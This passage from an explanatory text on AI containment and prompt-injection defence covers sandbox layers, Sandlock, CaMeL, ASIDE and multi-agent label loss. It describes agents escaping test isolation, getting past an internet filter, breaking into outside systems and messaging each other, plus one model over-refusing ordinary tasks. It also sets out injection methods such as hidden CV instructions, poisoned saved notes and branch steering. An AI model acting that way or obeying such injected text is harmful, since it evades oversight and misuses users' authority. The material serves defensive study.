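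If a learner had an independent 10% chance of getting past each of four layers, its chance of getting past all four would be 1 in 10,000. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though. The layers share hardware, so a fault like Rowhammer might affect several at once, and a learner that can break one layer is probably better than average at breaking the next. Detection may be more valuable than blocking, because it lets operators stop the test when the learner has got past only some of the layers.

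The system's output can bypass the layers. An image could exploit a flaw in the program a developer uses to view it, and a message could persuade the developer to help. Babcock and colleagues cite a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the AI, convinced people to release him even though they would lose money. Others later got the same result. The players knew it was a game, so the results are weak evidence of how a trained operator would behave when the consequences are real. Babcock and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system above a certain level of intelligence, and that at a still higher level even its logs require care.

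They divide containment measures by how much they burden developers. Light measures are about as troublesome as using an additional software library. Medium measures noticeably slow down the system or its development, and heavy ones make the system much less useful. One heavy measure is to let the system answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Each choice among four options carries at most two bits, so ten answers carry at most 20 bits. This leaves very little room for persuasion or malicious code, but nobody could use such a system to write software.

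In 2016 Babcock and colleagues thought that light measures were enough for existing research and that developers wouldn't adopt anything else. They expected this to change once systems had shown they could improve themselves. Agents that rewrite their own harnesses fit that description at least loosely, yet many run in sandboxes that a programmer can set up in an afternoon.

### A sandbox for agents in 2026

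An agent that helps a programmer may run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a virtual machine for each would be slow. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox of the same name that is meant to have low enough overhead to use for every command. It works on an ordinary Linux computer and doesn't need an administrator's permission.

Sandlock divides its rules by when they can be decided. Some are the same whatever the program does, such as which folders it may read and which it may write to. Sandlock gives these to the Linux kernel to enforce before the program starts. Other rules depend on what the program requests while running, such as a connection to a particular computer. For these, the kernel pauses the program and passes the request to a supervisor, a separate program that allows it, refuses it or carries it out on the program's behalf. If neither the kernel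 nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the request.

A program could trick the supervisor, as it could Native Client's runtime, by asking to contact a permitted address and then changing the address in memory after it has been checked. The supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. It also looks up the address of each permitted website at the start and keeps using it, so that nobody can later redirect the name to another computer.

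Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private files without network access, then pass its result to another stage that can use the network but can't open the files. This is less restrictive than the two-state automaton of the previous section, which cut off the whole program as soon as it read the secret. But Sandlock doesn't check what passes between the stages, so if a malicious document takes control of the stage that reads the files, that stage can still put a secret into its result.

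In Wang and Zheng's own preliminary tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker, a popular system for isolating programs, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock in total to run the same trivial command. A database handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise. Messages that went through the supervisor took 55 microseconds for a round trip instead of 20, which is a negligible delay for an agent that waits a second or more for a language model.

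There is less evidence for security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact a forbidden computer, and Sandlock passed them all. These checks show that Sandlock enforces its rules when a program openly tries to break them, but nobody tried to get around the rules.

Wang and Zheng say Sandlock does not cover flaws in the Linux kernel, leaks through side effects such as timing, or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. They recommend a virtual machine for code that may come from determined attackers. Leaving out kernel flaws is a serious limitation with a capable learner, because the kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, mostly drivers, and people find new flaws in it all the time. Against such a learner, Sandlock is at best one of Babcock and colleagues' layers. It is better suited to an agent that makes mistakes or follows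 instructions hidden in a web page.

Sandlock also can't check whether its rules are sensible. An agent may need to contact a company's server for a legitimate service, and the same server may accept uploads from anyone. Sandlock can allow some pages on a server and block others, but for encrypted connections the user must let it decrypt the traffic. Otherwise the user has to allow the whole server or block it entirely.

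### Whether the sandbox or its permissions failed

The AI company OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests that were set up incorrectly. In September an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

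These cases don't all have the same cause. Anthropic's was largely a matter of permissions. The way people had configured the tests let the models reach real organisations, and a sandbox that correctly enforces the wrong configuration will let the same thing happen. OpenAI's filter failed in the way Schneider's theory of monitors would predict, because a monitor protects only the routes it covers. The July attack involved at least a failure to isolate tests from each other, since the agents had found somewhere to leave each other messages. Such isolation is one of Babcock and colleagues' six requirements.

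None of this resembles the broken Java sandboxes that the infeasibility argument was about. A kernel with a proof like seL4's would not have prevented a break-in over a connection that the configuration allowed, because the proof assumes that the permitted connections are the right ones. Someone has to decide which connections a test needs and recheck the list whenever the test changes.

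## When the learner writes code into its surroundings

A sandbox limits the code running inside it, but the files written by that code often end up outside it. Suppose a coding assistant may save files only in one project folder and never starts a program on the developer's computer. When the developer later builds the project, some of the assistant's files run with the developer's permissions.

Babcock and colleagues hint at this problem in their slides. They note that a program that never calls a networking function can't make network connections unless it exploits a flaw or calls a function that nobody recognised as able to run code. A function that saves files can be one of these if something outside the sandbox later acts on the contents.

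### Written now, run later

| What the learner writes | What acts on it later | Whose authority it then has |
|---|---|---|
| A build script | The build tool, when a developer next builds the project | The developer's |
| A configuration file | The program whose settings it contains | That of the program's user |
| A package | The installer on every computer that downloads it | Each downloader's |
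| A note to itself | The same language model in a later session | The assistant's, including any tools it has gained since |
| A message to another agent | The other agent's language model | The other agent's |
| Text on a screen | The terminal that displays it | That of the person at the terminal |

A build script lists the commands that turn source code into a finished program, so it must be able to start other programs. If the developer's account can read the keys to the company's servers, the build script can too.

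Many configuration files name a program to start, for instance whenever someone saves a document. They may also contain the assistant's own restrictions. In the original forum exchange, someone worried that an AI might persuade a person to edit the file that lists its permissions. If that file is in a folder the assistant can write to, the assistant can edit it without persuading anyone. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden text could make GitHub's coding assistant edit its configuration to switch off its own requests for approval, and Microsoft then fixed the flaw.

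Packages are bundles of reusable code that programmers share online. Many installers run a script from the package during installation. A learner that can publish a package may therefore run code on computers it has never contacted.

Saved notes can take longer to have an effect. Suppose an assistant reads a web page with a hidden sentence claiming that the assistant's user wants a copy of every invoice sent to a certain address. The assistant saves this as a preference. A week later it starts a new session, loads its notes and sends the copies. By then the page may be gone, and the assistant reads nothing directly from a stranger in the new session.

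Even displayed text can act as code, because terminals execute the control sequences in it. The slides list a flaw from 2006 in which text on the screen could change the window's title and then make the terminal send the title back as input, as if the user had typed it. A harness can prevent this by removing control characters from a model's output before anyone displays it.

The delay between writing and running code makes all of this harder to police. When the assistant saves a build script, a monitor detects only an ordinary write to a permitted folder. Recognising the danger would require knowing which program will open the file next, perhaps months later and on another computer. The right permissions can also change before the code runs. In Wang and Zheng's example, a command needs network access to install packages, but the tests it prepares should not keep that access.

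Defenders can use the delay too. Sandlock can hold back everything a command writes so that its user can review the changes and keep or discard them. But someone still has to judge whether a build script is harmless, and no checker can do that for every script. It's often easier to run the build in a sandbox with the same permissions as the assistant, so that the script gains no authority when the developer starts it.

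### The confused deputy

In most of these cases, whatever acts on the text has permissions that the text's author lacks. It can therefore become a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

The programmer Norm Hardy described the original example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder contained the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

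The compiler did exactly what its designers had programmed it to do, and nobody had taken it over. It had no mechanism for tracking on whose behalf it was using each permission. EROS's capabilities avoid this problem because a user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

An assistant that runs on a language model is in a similar position. It has its user's permissions, and it reads text written by people who don't have those permissions.

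### Instructions and data in one stream

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His example is a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

This looks like the attack on the library's website, but a developer can fully prevent that attack by sending the command and the search term separately. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C argues that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as thoroughly. He advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit the damage it can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a bad use for a language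 model.

He also warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Logging failed tool calls is more promising, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an attack right.

His argument from next-token prediction is not conclusive. Processors also keep instructions and data in one memory, and write-or-execute still marks them apart. Perhaps someone could mark tokens in a similar way. But a model has to interpret data to use it. A database can store the name O'Brien without interpreting it, while an assistant that summarises a letter has to interpret "please pay by Friday" without paying. A mark could identify the sentence as data, but whether the model pays the bill would still depend on its training.

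Egor Zverev and colleagues made the first attempt to measure how well models keep the two apart, in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). They gave a model a task and some data, and added an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to one or the other. For example, the task might be to correct the spelling in a paragraph, and the probe might ask what colour grass is. A model that separates instructions from data should answer the question if it is part of the task, and only correct its spelling if it is part of the paragraph. The score is

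separation = (probes obeyed in the task but not in the data) / (probes obeyed in the task)

If a model obeys 80 of 100 probes when they are in the task, and still obeys 60 of those 80 when they are in the data, its score is 20/80, or 25%.

None of the nine models in the study had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Better prompts and further training didn't produce a model that separated them reliably and was still useful. Those models are old, but according to David C, the basic design was the same at the end of 2025.

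### Giving data a different form

The list of numbers that a language model looks up for the word "delete" is normally the same whether the word comes from the user or from a stranger's email, so the model has to infer its role from the context. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the lists for data. They split each one into pairs of numbers and rotated every pair by 90 degrees:

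(a, b) → (−b, a)

The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so a stranger can't avoid the rotation by convincingly imitating the user. The researchers then trained the models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, without showing them any attacks.

Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models trained without the rotation, and the models remained about as useful. The success rate of attacks hidden in data also fell, averaged over six models, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45% to 36% on another. The benefit varied a lot between models. On a third test, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

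To check that the rotation caused the improvement, Zverev and colleagues left only the hidden instructions unrotated. The model then followed those instructions almost twice as often.

ASIDE makes attacks less likely to succeed, whereas write-or-execute always stops the processor from running code in writable memory. If each malicious email independently has a 4.9% chance of success, an attacker who sends 50 has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The ASIDE experiments also covered only single requests in which the designers knew which text was data. The problem is harder for a learner that reads its own notes, because somebody has to decide whether those notes count as instructions.

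Newer models resist the standard attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on an adapted version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, such as answering email and paying bills, in which attackers hide instructions in the material the assistant reads. Without extra protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5.

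These figures measure successful attacks, not separation. Only 2.1% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, probably in part because it is a weak model that completed just 28% of the ordinary tasks. Fable 5 refused more than half of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5's perfect result may be due to the benchmark's fixed attacks. In a large public competition whose results appeared in March 2026, people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against every leading model they tried.

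### Making the plan before reading the email

Another approach accepts that the model can be confused and designs the system around that weakness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action.

Simple tasks can easily meet this standard. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. It can give each file to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can then at most be mistaken for an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a fake invoice.

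CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, handles more varied requests. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A language model called the planner sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, has Bob's address extracted from it and sends a reminder to that address.
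2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label that records where it came from.
3. A second language model, the reader, looks for Bob's address in the email. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email. The planner never sees it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that recipients must be trusted. If the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

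Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The reader may be fooled, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no step to forward email. The email might instead give the stranger's address as Bob's. The reader may well return that address, but the interpreter will find that it isn't on the list and ask the user before sending anything.

The labels stop the second attack. In 2023, Willison proposed a design with a planner and a reader, but it didn't track where values came from, so a false address could have reached the sending step unchecked.

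CaMeL lets a language model write and run new code for every request, which is dangerous according to the infeasibility argument. This is acceptable because no stranger can influence the code, and because the interpreter checks whether each value may be used in each action.

### What the protection costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, the rival system the paper introduces, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their own test set-up, so someone who knew CaMeL better might have got better results from it.

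Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the same five models with and without CaMeL on their version of the benchmark, which divides the work among several agents. On average, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

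Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to finish its program before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant can add a step if it discovers halfway through that it needs one, but CaMeL can only follow the program it has.

For the same reason, CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do what the landlord's email asks". The steps are in the email, which the planner must not read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of such designs.

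Researchers also adapted CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Since the planner has no access to the screen, its programs must cover everything that might appear there. They contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The assistant kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

An attacker can also exploit the program's branches. If the program is written to close any cookie notice that appears, an advertiser can design a banner that looks like one. The reader reports a cookie notice, the interpreter takes the branch for closing it, and the click opens the advertiser's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which of the existing steps the interpreter takes. A rule about trusted recipients doesn't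 help, because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to.

An attacker can also change what the assistant writes. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, an attacker who plants a false calendar entry can't redirect the message but can put nonsense in it.

The labels can be wrong. Suppose a program sets x to 0, then changes it to 1 if a private email mentions a merger. If it doesn't, the interpreter never runs the line that would have attached a label to x. Anyone who sees that x is still 0 learns that the email didn't mention a merger. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies of this kind. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a simpler, purpose-built language, because several features of Python make it hard to prove where information flows.

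Finally, someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, the assistant will keep asking for permission, and its user may start approving everything without looking.

### When one agent's data is another agent's instruction

The 0.2% of attacks that still worked against CaMeL all succeeded in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate it with three agents, each with its own CaMeL planner. One searches a database, another sends notifications, and an orchestrator assigns their tasks. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. An attacker has added a database entry with an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address as well.

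The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treat this entry as untrusted data, which their planners never see. The orchestrator then puts the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner reads the attacker's instruction and adds a step to its program, which then emails the details to the outside address.

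Every agent followed its rules, but the data lost its label when it passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions, any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data has some request for which that data can determine an agent's plan.

Their solution is to split each message into two parts. One contains instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and the other contains named values, which the planner can use in its program but can't see. The values keep their labels. The interpreter blocks the message if the instructions depend on anything a tool has returned. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The success rate on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

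A saved note is in effect a message from an agent to its next session, so it needs the same treatment. If the assistant had stored the label with the supposed preference about invoices, the next session could have treated the preference as a claim from a web page. But a learner that is never allowed to follow notes that draw on something it has read will have trouble learning from books, manuals or other people.

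### No more authority than the least trusted author

These defences have a common principle, which is that nothing should run with more authority than its least trusted author. If a₁ to aₙ are all the people and programs whose text influenced a string s, then

authority(s) ⊆ authority(a₁) ∩ authority(a₂) ∩ … ∩ authority(aₙ)

In other words, running s may affect only what each person who wrote part of it could already affect. David C quotes a version for language models that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person.

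The rule would have protected the billing records, because the compiler could have written to the file only if the user was allowed to. It also implies that an assistant's build script should run in the assistant's sandbox. If the assistant read a stranger's web page before writing the script, the stranger may be one of the script's authors, so the script should have even less authority.

The rule causes problems when the learner's job is to write software for other people. A backup program has to read all of its user's files, but the learner that writes it has no permission to read them, and nobody would want to grant that permission. Taken literally, the rule therefore makes the program useless. It would also forbid much of ordinary computing, since people regularly run strangers' programs with the same permissions they have themselves.

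One option is for someone with the necessary authority to vouch for the program. This works if that person can judge it, but a learner may produce code much faster than anyone can read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. A mistake does more harm when people run more copies of the program, and in their slides Babcock and colleagues accordingly treat publishing an AI's output as much riskier than showing it to its developers.

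The user can also give the program only the permissions that its task requires. A backup program must read every file, but it only needs to write to the backup disk and doesn't need the network. In a sandbox with those permissions, a malicious version could ruin the backups but couldn't send the files to anyone. These permissions still break the rule, but only for reading, and the user knows exactly what they have entrusted to the program.

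Some software can't be limited to such narrow permissions. If a learner writes a compiler, it becomes a hidden author of every program people build with it, and those programs need permissions of their own. There is also usually no record of who influenced a program. CaMeL's labels exist only inside its interpreter, and an ordinary file doesn't show which web pages its author had read.

### A step that needs all three

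The hardest cases arise when one step needs private data, text from strangers and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison, cited by Wang and Zheng, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Confining a single process can't remove the danger, because legitimate work often needs all three. For example, an assistant answering a customer's question about a bill has to read the customer's email, look up the account and send a reply.

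Sandlock's separate stages can help here. One stage could read the email without access to the accounts or the network, and pass on only an eight-digit account number and one of five types of question. This is at most about 29 bits, too few to hold a hidden instruction. The next stage, which never sees the email, could look up the account and send a standard answer to the address on file. An attacker could then cause a customer to receive an unwanted letter about their own bill, but couldn't obtain anyone else's bill.

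This works because the answer needs so little from the email. An assistant that negotiates with a supplier has to read the supplier's arguments, know the highest price the company will pay and write replies that take both into account. No division into stages can keep the secret price from affecting what the supplier reads, because the company wants the replies to depend on it. A monitor can block any offer above the limit, and a person can approve each message before it goes out, but a skilled negotiator at the supplier may still work out the approximate limit from the replies.
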